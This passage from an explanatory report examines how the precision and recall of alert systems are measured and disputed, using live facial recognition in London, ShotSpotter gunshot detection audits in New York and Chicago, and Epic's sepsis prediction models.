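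A precision of 0% also means little when it comes from one alert. The rail pilot could easily have had no alerts at all, and then it would have had no precision to report. The absence of correct alerts is much better evidence. When something never happens in *n* tries, its rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is one in 167,000 faces. Croydon had about one correct alert per 1,600 faces. Correct alerts were therefore probably at least 100 times rarer at the stations, which is too large a difference to be explained by chance.

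This could reflect a low base rate, either because few wanted people were travelling by train or because British Transport Police (BTP) was looking for fewer people. The first thing to check is the length of the watchlist, but BTP's description of the pilot gives neither that nor the threshold, though it does name the algorithm, NEC's NeoFace M40. The watchlist contained people wanted by the police or the courts, or subject to court orders, and the aim was to catch those wanted for serious offences.

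A shorter list would reduce the number of alerts, but it would not by itself make them less reliable. Suppose that the list has $N$ people, that each accounts for an average share $q$ of the passing faces, and that the system recognises a share $r$ of them. Suppose also that each entry has a small chance $\varphi$ of matching a stranger's face. The base rate is then $Nq$ and the false positive rate is about $N\varphi$. Putting these into the formula for precision gives:

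$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{Nqr}{Nqr + N\varphi} = \frac{qr}{qr + \varphi}$$

The length of the list cancels out, so precision depends on whether the people on it walk past the camera ($q$) and how well the system tells them from strangers ($r$ and $\varphi$).

Wanted people seem to pass through London's stations. The Met's log for 2026 includes one deployment at King's Cross station, two at Paddington and one at Cab Road, beside Waterloo station. Together they produced 21 correct alerts from about 65,500 faces. At that rate, BTP would have had about 160 correct alerts from half a million faces. Even with a watchlist a tenth as long, it should have had about 16. People outside a station may differ from those on the concourse, but probably not enough to explain why BTP had no correct alerts.

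A stricter threshold probably doesn't explain it either. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of a different system, a threshold strict enough to remove every false alert still kept 83% of the correct ones. The remaining explanations are a watchlist of people who don't use those stations, a very short watchlist, or a problem with the cameras or the setup. Fraser Sampson, a biometrics specialist quoted by Российская газета, listed several variables that have to be right, including the location, the time of day, the make-up of the watchlist and the chance that particular people will be there. They apparently were right in Croydon. The Met says that it draws up a fresh list for each deployment, and 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place locally.

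BTP could rule out a fault quite cheaply by adding a few volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

### The people who walked past unflagged

The figures from the two pilots and the Met don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert. That number is the missing denominator, and without it nobody can calculate recall. When a listed person passes unrecognised, the system deletes their data along with everyone else's, so the police can't go back and count. According to POST, people assess the accuracy of facial recognition mainly by its false positives, perhaps because those are the errors that get noticed.

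Planted volunteers solve this. In 2022, 401 of them, mostly actors and extras along with some police cadets, joined the crowds at five live deployments in London and Cardiff. Each was meant to walk past the cameras ten times, with staff scanning a badge to log every walk, for a total of nearly 4,000 walks. The police kept the video. In 2026 the National Physical Laboratory ran it through Apollo 4, a system made by Corsight. (The Met's own system comes from NEC, and the 2022 test was of NEC's algorithm.)

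The laboratory ran the video twice. In the first run, the watchlist contained the volunteers' photos and about 180,000 police custody images, so any walk without a correct match was a miss. In the second, it contained only the custody images, so any match to a volunteer was a false alert. Real watchlists are about a tenth of that size or smaller, and the laboratory assumed that a tenth of the images would produce a tenth of the false alerts.

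The table below applies its results to a hypothetical crowd of a million faces, 700 of them on a watchlist of 18,000, which is close to what the Met's figures imply for London. Corsight's thresholds are on a different scale from NEC's.

| Threshold | Recall | Listed people caught | Listed people missed | False alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 657 | 43 | 1,200 | 65% |
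| 50 | 91.7% | 642 | 58 | 530 | 45% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 625 | 75 | 175 | 22% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 607 | 93 | 50 | 8% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 582 | 118 | none seen | – |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 prevents about 1,150 false alerts, but the system misses 50 more listed people. Raising it from 60 to 63 prevents perhaps 50 more false alerts, and the system misses another 25 people. The best setting depends on how bad it is to stop a stranger compared with missing a suspect, which the test can't determine. But an operator who publishes only false alerts will always look better with a higher threshold, because the extra misses go unreported.

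If the Met's system had a recall between 83% and 94%, the 2,067 correct alerts in its annual figures would mean that it missed listed people between about 140 and 420 times. The real number is probably higher. The volunteers had been told to walk normally and not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera, and the laboratory used clear photos taken the same day. A wanted person's custody photo may be old, and they may turn away when they see the signs announcing the cameras. Even for the volunteers, recall at a threshold of 55 varied with conditions, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

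The test provides much weaker evidence about false alerts. The numbers in the table come from 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45, seven at 55 and two at 60. These were also concentrated in a few people, with the seven at 55 coming from three volunteers. This suggests that someone who resembles a person on the list may trigger alerts repeatedly. An average of one in 315,000 faces would understate that person's risk. Even with no false alerts, 4,000 walks are too few to tell whether the real rate is one in 20,000 or one in 300,000. Distinguishing between those rates requires data on millions of faces in actual use.

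Deployments therefore give better data on false alerts, while planted volunteers give better data on misses. Police could combine the two by sending a few volunteers past the cameras at every deployment. Ten volunteers at each of the Met's 203 deployments would have made about 2,000 walks in a year, enough to estimate recall to within about two percentage points in real operating conditions.

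## Deciding what counts as a confirmed outcome: gunshot detection

A police officer in London can usually check a facial recognition alert within minutes by speaking to the person. A gunshot is harder to check because it is over before anyone arrives. Many US cities use ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and sends police to the spot. Its maker, SoundThinking, claims it is 97% accurate. City auditors in Chicago and New York reviewed what officers found at the scene and could confirm only 8% to 20% of alerts. The company and the auditors disagree mainly about how to count an alert when officers find nothing.

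### From a loud noise to a patrol car

A policy document from the New York City Police Department, the NYPD's *ShotSpotter* (2026), describes the process. The sensors are ordinary microphones high above the street, and at least three must pick up a sharp, sudden sound. Software calculates where the sound came from and filters out noises that are clearly something else. A SoundThinking employee then listens to a clip of a few seconds and either sends the police an alert or dismisses the sound, ideally within a minute. (A draft of the policy stated that the system does not use AI or machine learning. The NYPD removed this after members of the public pointed out that neither term has a standard definition.)

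Software and human reviewers therefore jointly decide what gets flagged in this funnel, and the reviewers make a large difference. In Houston, they forwarded only 5,450 of 15,449 possible gunshots over about two years, according to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024).

When an alert arrives, a dispatcher sends a patrol. The officers look for victims, witnesses and shell casings, the metal cases that most guns eject when fired. They then report an outcome code, which the audits rely on.

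### What officers found in Chicago and New York

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers all 50,176 alerts that police responded to from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded a gun-related crime for 4,556 of them. The summary reports this as 9.1%, the share of all alerts, but the share is 10.9% if the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome are excluded. The higher figure may be better, because many of the missing outcomes may be on another record. The dispatch database also had 8,379 ShotSpotter records marked as duplicates, which is close to the number of alerts with no outcome.

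Neither percentage quite measures how often there was a shot. The gun-related total includes 239 cases of illegal handgun possession, which don't show that anyone fired. It leaves out 766 cases of criminal damage, some of which may have involved bullet holes. The largest group of alerts, 29,480, ended with the code "other police service", which doesn't distinguish between officers finding spent fireworks and finding nothing.

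The inspectors could also match 1,056 alerts (2.1%) to at least one stop, involving 1,740 people in total. Officers found a gun in stops after 152 of those alerts. This is an undercount, because another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but had no matching event number. The inspectors read 72 of these. In 13, the officer was responding to a particular alert, and in ten, the officer cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as part of the reason for a stop or for how they conducted it. So an alert that nobody confirms can still help to justify searching someone weeks later.

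In the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence*, Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general, described the study as "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value". The inspectors did not try to measure the system's accuracy, so quoting 9% as its accuracy misuses the figure.

New York's figures come from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024. The auditors first chose July 2022, because ShotSpotter had its lowest contract score of the financial year that month, and September 2022, because it was the latest month available. Police had confirmed 20% and 17% of the alerts in those months. The auditors thought this was so low that they added January to June 2023, when the monthly figures ranged from 8% to 13%. The sample wasn't random,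 and the auditors warn against projecting from it, but the long-run figure is similar. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defenders' office that wants the city to drop the system, obtained police tracking data for 2015 to 2024. Police had confirmed 16.6% of 75,266 alerts.

The auditors counted an alert as confirmed if police found a gun, ballistic evidence, video, an eyewitness or a victim, if they made an arrest on the spot, or if someone called 911, the emergency number, to report a shooting. For June 2023 they also separated the remaining alerts into two groups:

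| Outcome on the day | Alerts | Share | Average time on scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 122 | 13% | – |
| Unfounded (such as firecrackers) | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Total | 940 | 100% | |

(An appendix gives the total as 943, probably because it includes a few duplicates.) Multiplying the times by the counts gives 426.9 hours spent on alerts that police did not confirm. This figure assumes one officer per alert, so it doubles if officers work in pairs. It may also be too high or too low because the recorded time ends when the dispatcher hears the outcome, not when the officers leave.

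### How the vendor gets 97%

SoundThinking bases its accuracy figure on customers' complaints. A police department that believes the system has made a mistake can report it, and the company investigates and decides whether there was an error. Every other alert counts as correct. The company hired Edgeworth Economics, a consultancy, to check the results. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, when the system sent 270,367 alerts. The errors included missed shots and wrong locations. False alerts made up only 0.36%.

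SoundThinking calls this last figure a false positive rate, but it is closer to the share of flags that are wrong, if customers report every wrong one.

There is good reason to doubt that police departments report every false alert. In June 2023, New York police recorded 5% of alerts as unfounded, about 14 times the national rate of reported false alerts. New York might be unusual, but it seems more likely that most departments don't file a report each time officers find firecrackers. Edgeworth Economics tested for under-reporting by recalculating the results as if the customers that reported the fewest errors had reported as many as a customer at the tenth percentile. Calculated accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But a customer at the tenth percentile also reports very few errors, so the test can't detect under-reporting that nearly all customers share.

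The two rules give very different accuracy figures for New York in June 2023. Under the vendor's rule, accuracy would have been 95% if the police had reported all 47 unfounded alerts, and 100% if they had reported none. Under the auditors' rule, it was 13%. The difference between 95% and 13% is entirely due to the 771 unconfirmed alerts.

### Does finding nothing mean that nothing happened?

The NYPD rejected the auditors' measure. SoundThinking (2024) quotes the police's reply that "there is no direct correlation in comparing ShotSpotter alerts to confirmed shootings", because police can confirm a shooting only when they recover evidence or find a witness or victim. The company likewise argues that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence".

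They have a point, since revolvers don't eject casings, a gun fired inside a car may leave its casings there, and some people pick them up. Witnesses may refuse to talk, and at night officers often can't get footage from private cameras. SoundThinking also provided recordings of alerts that police never confirmed, which it says anyone would recognise as gunfire. The company chose the recordings, so they show that some unconfirmed alerts were real but not how many.

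A failed search is still some evidence of no shot, and its strength depends on how often officers find something when there was one. In June 2023, 33 of the 122 confirmed alerts had no matching 911 call, so police must have confirmed them in some other way. If all 771 unconfirmed alerts were also real shots, there were 804 shots that nobody phoned about, and police found evidence of only one in 24. That seems very low for officers who had a location and arrived, on average, within five minutes of the noise.

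Durham, North Carolina, offers a better test. Researchers at Duke University evaluated a year-long pilot there, and the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor summarises their results. Police responded to reports from ShotSpotter, from 911 callers, or from both, and looked for evidence of gunfire each time. (The counts below come from rounded percentages, so they may be out by a few.)

| Who reported the noise | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
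|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| 911 caller only | 405 | 113 | 28% |
| Both | 217 | 96 | 44% |

Missing casings and witnesses who don't talk should affect all three rows. Yet police confirmed reports from callers alone three times as often as reports from ShotSpotter alone, even though ShotSpotter gives officers more precise locations. For nearly all of the ShotSpotter-only alerts to be real, shots that nobody phoned about would have to leave evidence only a fifth as often as shots that both a caller and the system reported. People are probably more likely to call when they hear many shots or see someone hurt, so some difference is plausible, but a fivefold difference is harder to believe.

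According to BDS, New York's alerts rise by 200–250% around 4 July and by 175–375% around New Year's Eve, while the share that police confirm falls. The simplest explanation is that the system sometimes mistakes fireworks for gunfire. The pattern would be harder to explain if almost all unconfirmed alerts were real shots with missing evidence, although some people do fire guns to celebrate, and busy officers may search less carefully on those nights.

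SoundThinking's strongest-looking counterargument is that 75–80% of shootings in New York go unreported to 911, so a lack of calls is weak evidence that an alert was false. The company takes this figure from a 2018 police report. A similar national talking point, that 88% go unreported, comes from a study of Washington, DC, that used ShotSpotter's own data. That study presumably counted each alert as a shooting, and if so, its result can't also be evidence that the alerts were right. The company's reply to the Chicago inspectors has the same problem, because it argued that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. By that standard, every alert would count as confirmed.

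The police are therefore right that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. But the evidence from Durham and from holidays makes it very unlikely that most unconfirmed alerts are real.

### Three outcomes and a range

The solution is to stop forcing every alert into one of two boxes. An operator can sort outcomes into three:

- *confirmed*, where there is evidence, other than the alert itself, that the flag was right
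- *refuted*, where there is positive evidence that it was wrong, such as spent fireworks
- *unresolved*, where there is neither

Write $C$, $R$ and $U$ for the three counts. Precision is lowest if every unresolved flag was wrong and highest if every one was right:

$$\frac{C}{C+R+U} \;\le\; \text{precision} \;\le\; \frac{C+U}{C+R+U}$$

For New York in June 2023, the share of alerts counted as confirmed ranges from 13% (122/940) under the auditors' rule to 95% (893/940) under the vendor's. Each side presents its end of the range as the answer. Brad Lander, then the Comptroller, did this when he announced the audit. "Chasing down car backfires and construction noise does not make us safer," he said in the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations*, but his auditors had evidence of a harmless cause for only 5% of alerts.

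Leaving out the unresolved cases and dividing 122 by 169 gives 72%, which is almost certainly too high. The calculation would be fair only if resolved and unresolved alerts were equally likely to be real, and they probably aren't. One casing can prove that there was a shot, but it is much harder to prove that there wasn't one, so false alerts are more likely to stay unresolved.

The confirmed group may also contain mistakes. Most of the 122 had a matching 911 call, which was enough to count as confirmation under the auditors' definition. But callers can mistake fireworks for gunshots, so the true minimum may be a little below 13%.

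Chicago publishes no separate code for refuted alerts, so the share of alerts that were real could be anywhere from 9% to nearly 100%. Police databases can also obscure the difference between unconfirmed and refuted alerts. According to BDS, a column in the NYPD's tracking spreadsheet marks confirmed alerts "TRUE" and unconfirmed alerts "FALSE", even though the department told auditors that unconfirmed alerts might be real.

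### Narrowing the range

A range of 13% to 95% is honest but too wide to be of much use. What would help most is knowing how often officers find evidence of a real shot that nobody phoned about. Call this share $v$. In June 2023, 89 confirmed alerts had a matching call and 33 did not. If the callers were all right, then:

$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{89 + 33/v}{940}$$

In Durham, police found evidence for 44% of the reports that came from both a caller and the system. Using that for $v$ gives a precision of 17% in New York. Precision rises to 25% if shots that nobody calls in leave evidence half as often, and to 41% if they leave it a quarter as often. These are rough guesses based on another city's police, but they suggest that the true precision is nearer the auditors' end of the range.

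New York could estimate precision better by investigating a random sample of unresolved alerts more thoroughly. Detectives might return in daylight, knock on doors and collect private video. If they checked 100 of the 771 and found that 20 were gunfire, precision would be about 29%, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 24% to 37%. A few of the other 80 sampled alerts might still be real, but the range would be about 13 percentage points wide instead of 82.

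The NYPD may already do much of this work. It told the auditors that most alerts lead to a complaint report and a follow-up investigation by detectives, and that later findings might raise the number of confirmed shootings. But the department doesn't record those findings with the original alert. Doing so would take little extra work and would move some alerts out of the unresolved group.

Police can measure recall and how accurately the system locates gunfire by firing test shots at known times and places. To learn about false alerts, they would also have to set off fireworks and make other loud noises. Even then, as with any benchmark, the results would not establish precision on the street, which depends on how many real shots and fireworks there are. The law review article *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that SoundThinking has largely skipped such testing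 and that its accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis. In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), the company denies that it has never published results from validation tests.

Police could measure $v$ more cheaply and directly by leaving spent casings at randomly chosen spots and counting how often a patrol sent to the area finds them.

Records of gunshot injuries are useful because they exist whether or not the system raised an alert. In Durham's pilot area, someone was shot in 52 incidents. ShotSpotter sent an alert for 26 of them, and someone called 911 for 50. Human or system error caused eight of the 26 misses. If the other 18 were all incidents the system isn't designed to detect, such as indoor gunfire, it caught 26 of the remaining 34, or 76%. Injury records can confirm only a few unresolved alerts, though, because most shots don't hit anyone.

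### What New York paid for

The city's contract had its own definition of success. From March 2022, ShotSpotter had to reach 90% on this measure:

$$\frac{\text{alerts sent}}{\text{alerts sent} + \text{missed shootings} + \text{shootings wrongly dismissed}}$$

If SoundThinking fell short of its target in a borough for at least two months in a quarter, the city received a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough. SoundThinking calls the target a "90% accuracy rate", but the formula is meant to measure recall. It doesn't measure recall properly, because it counts alerts as successes whether or not there was a shot and includes missed shootings only if police confirm them.

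Using one standard for alerts and another for misses makes a large difference to the score. Manhattan's monthly figures for 2022 add up to 1,518 alerts and 213 missed or wrongly dismissed shootings, which gives a score of 88% when every alert counts as a detected shooting. If police confirmed those alerts at the long-run citywide rate of 16.6%, only about 252 were confirmed shootings, and the system caught about 54% of the confirmed total.

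False alerts improve the contract score. In December 2022, Manhattan had 143 alerts and 18 missed or dismissed shootings, for a score of 89%. Nineteen extra alerts for fireworks would have raised it to 90% without the system detecting any more shootings. The New York City Comptroller concluded that the contract gave SoundThinking a "strong incentive to over-report loud noises". New York's formula contains no penalty for false alerts. SoundThinking says it is "absolutely false" that it isn't contractually liable for them, and it may be liable in other cities.

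It is less clear whether the company responded to the incentive. The timing is consistent with a response. In the first half of 2023, the contract score rose above 90% in all five boroughs, while police confirmed a smaller share of alerts than in the two months sampled from 2022. However, two months is a short baseline, gunfire varies with the seasons, and the company had also moved and replaced sensors in Harlem to reduce misses. A better test would compare the confirmed share for every month before and after March 2022, and the NYPD has the data to do it.

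New York could remove the incentive by counting an alert as a success only when police confirm it, the rule it already uses for misses. The target would then have to be well below 90%, and the company would have a reason to help police find out what happened after each alert.

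## Estimating what the system missed: hospital alerts and cancer screening

Most disclosures leave out missed cases, because nobody acts on a case the system overlooked, so nobody records the truth about it. Hospitals, however, test and treat patients whether or not the software raises an alert, so researchers can later look up what happened to the patients it didn't flag. Some of the best public evidence on misses therefore concerns *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to overlook. Hundreds of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, to predict sepsis.

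### The Michigan study of 2021

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used data such as laboratory results and medication orders to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. It was already in wide use when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019. They counted a stay as flagged if the score reached 6, and used official criteria to identify from the records which patients had sepsis.

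They reported 6,971 stays with alerts and 2,552 with sepsis, of which the system missed 1,709. Subtraction gives the rest of the two-by-two table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Precision was 12% (843 of 6,971) and recall was 33% (843 of 2,552). The system classified 30,618 stays correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Software that never raised an alert would have classified all 35,903 stays without sepsis correctly, an accuracy of 93%.

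Epic objected to the threshold of 6. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that this was a low setting, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alerts. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases than the 1,709 missed at 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The threshold also can't explain the poor AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and the 0.5 expected from guessing.

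A better explanation is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says Epic developed the model from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, objected that "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". A test built on Epic's definition can't show whether the software finds the patients clinicians overlook.

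### The 183 patients who might have benefited

Recall includes flagged patients whom doctors are already treating, even though the alert may add nothing to their care. So the Michigan researchers also counted the flagged sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics by three hours after the sepsis began. There were 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the 1,709 missed patients did get antibiotics in time. That is enough to calculate recall separately for patients whom doctors treated promptly and those whom they didn't:

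| Sepsis patients | Alert | No alert | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in time | 660 | about 1,025 | 39% |
| Antibiotics late or never | 183 | about 684 | 21% |

The software did worst on the patients who most needed it. Even so, 21% is three times the 7% that many readers will have taken away. Jercich wrote that the model identified only 7% of sepsis patients "who were missed by a clinician", but the 7% is a share of all sepsis patients, including the many whom doctors treated on time.

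Epic defended itself by citing the same 183 patients as people doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a fair use of the number, but it is the most the alerts could have achieved, because a doctor would still have had to see each alert in time, believe it and act on it. Finding each of these patients would also have taken 38 alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to check a patient and how much harm a delay does, and the study measured neither.

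### How the time window changes the result

A sepsis alert is a prediction, so evaluators have to decide how soon sepsis must follow for the alert to count as correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested two time windows on the same data. They studied 145,885 adult visits to two public emergency departments in Houston in 2023, including any hospital stay that followed. Alerts appeared in 7,183 of these visits.

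| | Sepsis at any time in the visit | Sepsis within six hours of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts counted as right | 2,253 | 550 |
| Alerts counted as wrong | 4,930 | 6,633 |
| Precision | 31.4% | 7.7% |
| Sepsis cases with no alert | 3,180 | 3,180 |
| Recall as published | 41.5% | 14.7% |

The paper gives the second precision as 7.6%, apparently by rounding down. The longer window suits an alert to monitor a patient, and the shorter one suits an alert to treat a patient immediately. But the longer window also counts alerts as correct if they arrived after the sepsis had started. About half of the 2,253 did, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

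The recall of 14.7% is too high because the six-hour calculation includes only 3,730 of the 5,433 sepsis cases. The other 1,703 had both an alert and sepsis, but not within the window, and the paper moves them to the "not sepsis" column. Putting them back lowers recall to 10%. Readers can catch this mistake by checking that the number of true cases stays the same when only the window changes. The paper also states that 1,126 alerts came six hours or less before sepsis, which conflicts with the 550 used in the calculation. If 1,126 were the right count, precision would be 16%.

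Some of the 3,180 misses may not be due to errors by the model. The alert appears only when a clinician opens the patient's record, so a patient could have a high score that nobody saw.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked how much of the model's success came after doctors already suspected sepsis. They took 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and ignored all scores after a chosen moment:

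| Scores counted | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 16% | 79% | 0.87 |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 8% | 38% | 0.62 |
| Until doctors first ordered a relevant test or treatment | 5% | 20% | 0.47 |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the base rate, so a hospital would have done as well by picking patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered something relevant before the patient met the criteria, and the model used some of those orders as inputs. Much of its apparent skill must have come from doctors' suspicions. Some of the drop may instead be because the model has less data early in a stay.

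### The newer Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system to give a recall of 60%, so that figure is not a finding of the study.

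| Health system | Base rate | Threshold | Precision per stay | Precision within 12 hours | Recall if excluded cases count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% | 3% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 7.1% | 29 | 26% | 4% | 51% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 37 | 25% | 5% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% | 5% | 48% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, which had a precision of only 7% to 14% at the same recall. For the patients it caught, the new version's median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

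Sepsis was least common at MetroHealth and nearly three times as common at Michigan, but precision was higher at MetroHealth because the false positive rate was about 4% there and 17% at Michigan. Test results carry over less reliably between populations that differ this much in how sick patients are, and Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital run its own test.

The last column is a recalculation. The developer advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. They made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases. Doctors may well have recognised many of them on arrival, but the software gave no usable warning, so 60% overstates the share of all sepsis patients flagged in advance.

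*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports worse performance, with an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the review covered 22 studies of several Epic tools, none of which had an average AUC above 0.79. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That seems fair for the sepsis model, since Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version. The 0.65 average still matters to the organisations that haven't upgraded.

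The precision within 12 hours is so low partly because it is calculated per score instead of per stay. A patient who stays for days can receive hundreds of scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues found the same gap at three hospitals near Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The new model's precision was 14.5% per stay but about 4% per prediction. The per-prediction figure means about 24 false alerts for each true one, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

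Counting by stay can also distort comparisons. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* that a longer stay tends to have a higher peak score by chance alone, because it contains more scores. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

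### Selective labels

An operator has a *selective labels* problem when it learns the truth only about the cases it flagged or acted on. Live facial recognition in London is an extreme example. Hospitals have a milder form of it, since their records cover every patient but depend on what doctors decided to do.

Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a common research definition that requires worsening organ function and doctors' orders for both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If nobody suspects an infection, doctors don't place these orders, and the patient counts as not having sepsis. An alert for that patient would count as false, and no alert as correct. The worst misses, those by both the software and the doctors, therefore appear in the table as successes. True recall is probably lower than the published figure, but nobody can tell from these records by how much.

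An alert can also help create the sepsis label that confirms it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient meets half of the definition of sepsis, whether or not they have a serious infection. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, and found no significant change. This is only partly reassuring, because all four health systems had already been using alerts from the original model.

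Even with perfect records, the number of misses depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The model ranked patients best under the definition with the fewest cases (an AUC of 0.94), but its precision was highest under the one with the most, which was also the definition used to train it. A hospital could more than halve its count of sepsis cases by switching definitions, and would probably lower its count of misses too, without changing how it treated patients.

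### When treatment makes a correct alert look wrong

Suppose an alert correctly warns that a patient is about to develop sepsis. A doctor gives antibiotics and the infection clears. The record then shows an alert and no sepsis, which counts as a false positive.

The effect on the figures can be large. Imagine software that flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and misses another 200. Its precision is 30% and its recall is 60%. If doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent half of the 300 cases, only 150 flagged patients go on to develop sepsis:

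| | Alerts ignored | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 300 | 150 |
| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 200 | 200 |
| Measured precision | 30% | 15% |
| Measured recall | 60% | 43% |

The alerts have spared 150 people from sepsis, and the software looks worse on both measures.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* warns that any model that leads to effective treatment may make its own predictions less accurate in this way. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still look accurate. For example, if it predicts that a treatment will fail and doctors withhold the treatment, the patient may die and the prediction will look correct. A fall in measured accuracy after launch is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because the software could be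 failing or saving lives.

For the sepsis models, though, successful treatment probably explains little of the low precision. The Boston hospitals ran the new version in "silent" mode, so staff never saw the alerts. Its precision per hospital stay was 14.5% at a recall of 62%, no better than the 13% to 26% that Wong and colleagues found where staff did see them. If alerts had been preventing a large share of cases, precision should have been higher in silent mode. The comparison is rough, because the hospitals differ and the Boston ones used a version that Epic had not adapted to their patients. Even in silent mode, doctors would also have prevented some cases on their own.

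*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes such a silent trial as a standard step before launch. The trial is the best time to measure precision and recall, because the alerts can't yet affect outcomes. Once a system is live, a hospital can still see what happens without alerts by silencing a random selection of them. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes an emergency department that did this, showing alerts for 285 patients and silencing them for 313. Comparing the two groups shows what the alerts changed, which matters more to patients than whether each prediction came true.

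Some hospitals will be unwilling to silence a warning they believe in. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) instead explores statistical methods that try to adjust for the treatment patients received. Unlike random silencing, these methods need assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

### Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

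Many operators don't have a record of what happened to everyone. They can still estimate how many cases they missed by checking some of the unflagged ones, and the method works as well for benefit claims that fraud software passed as for patients. It has five steps:

1. List every case in the cohort that the system scored and did not flag. Flags that a reviewer dismissed need a separate list.
2. Choose a sample with random numbers, not by picking complaints or suspicious-looking cases.
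3. Have experts decide what was true of each case. They shouldn't know what the system did, so it helps to mix in some flagged cases.
4. Multiply the number of misses in the sample by the number of unflagged cases per case checked. This multiplier is the *weight*.
5. Add the correct flags to get the total number of true cases, then calculate recall and its margin of error.

The Houston figures make a good test because the true number of missed cases is known. Of the 138,702 visits without an alert, 3,180 (2.3%) involved sepsis. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 46 of these misses. Each sampled visit represents about 69 visits, so the estimate is about 3,190 missed cases. Adding the 2,253 flagged cases gives a recall of 41.4%, compared with the actual 41.5%. The standard 95% interval runs from about 35% to 48%. Checking 2,000 visits instead of all 138,702 is therefore enough to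 show that the software misses more than half of all sepsis cases.

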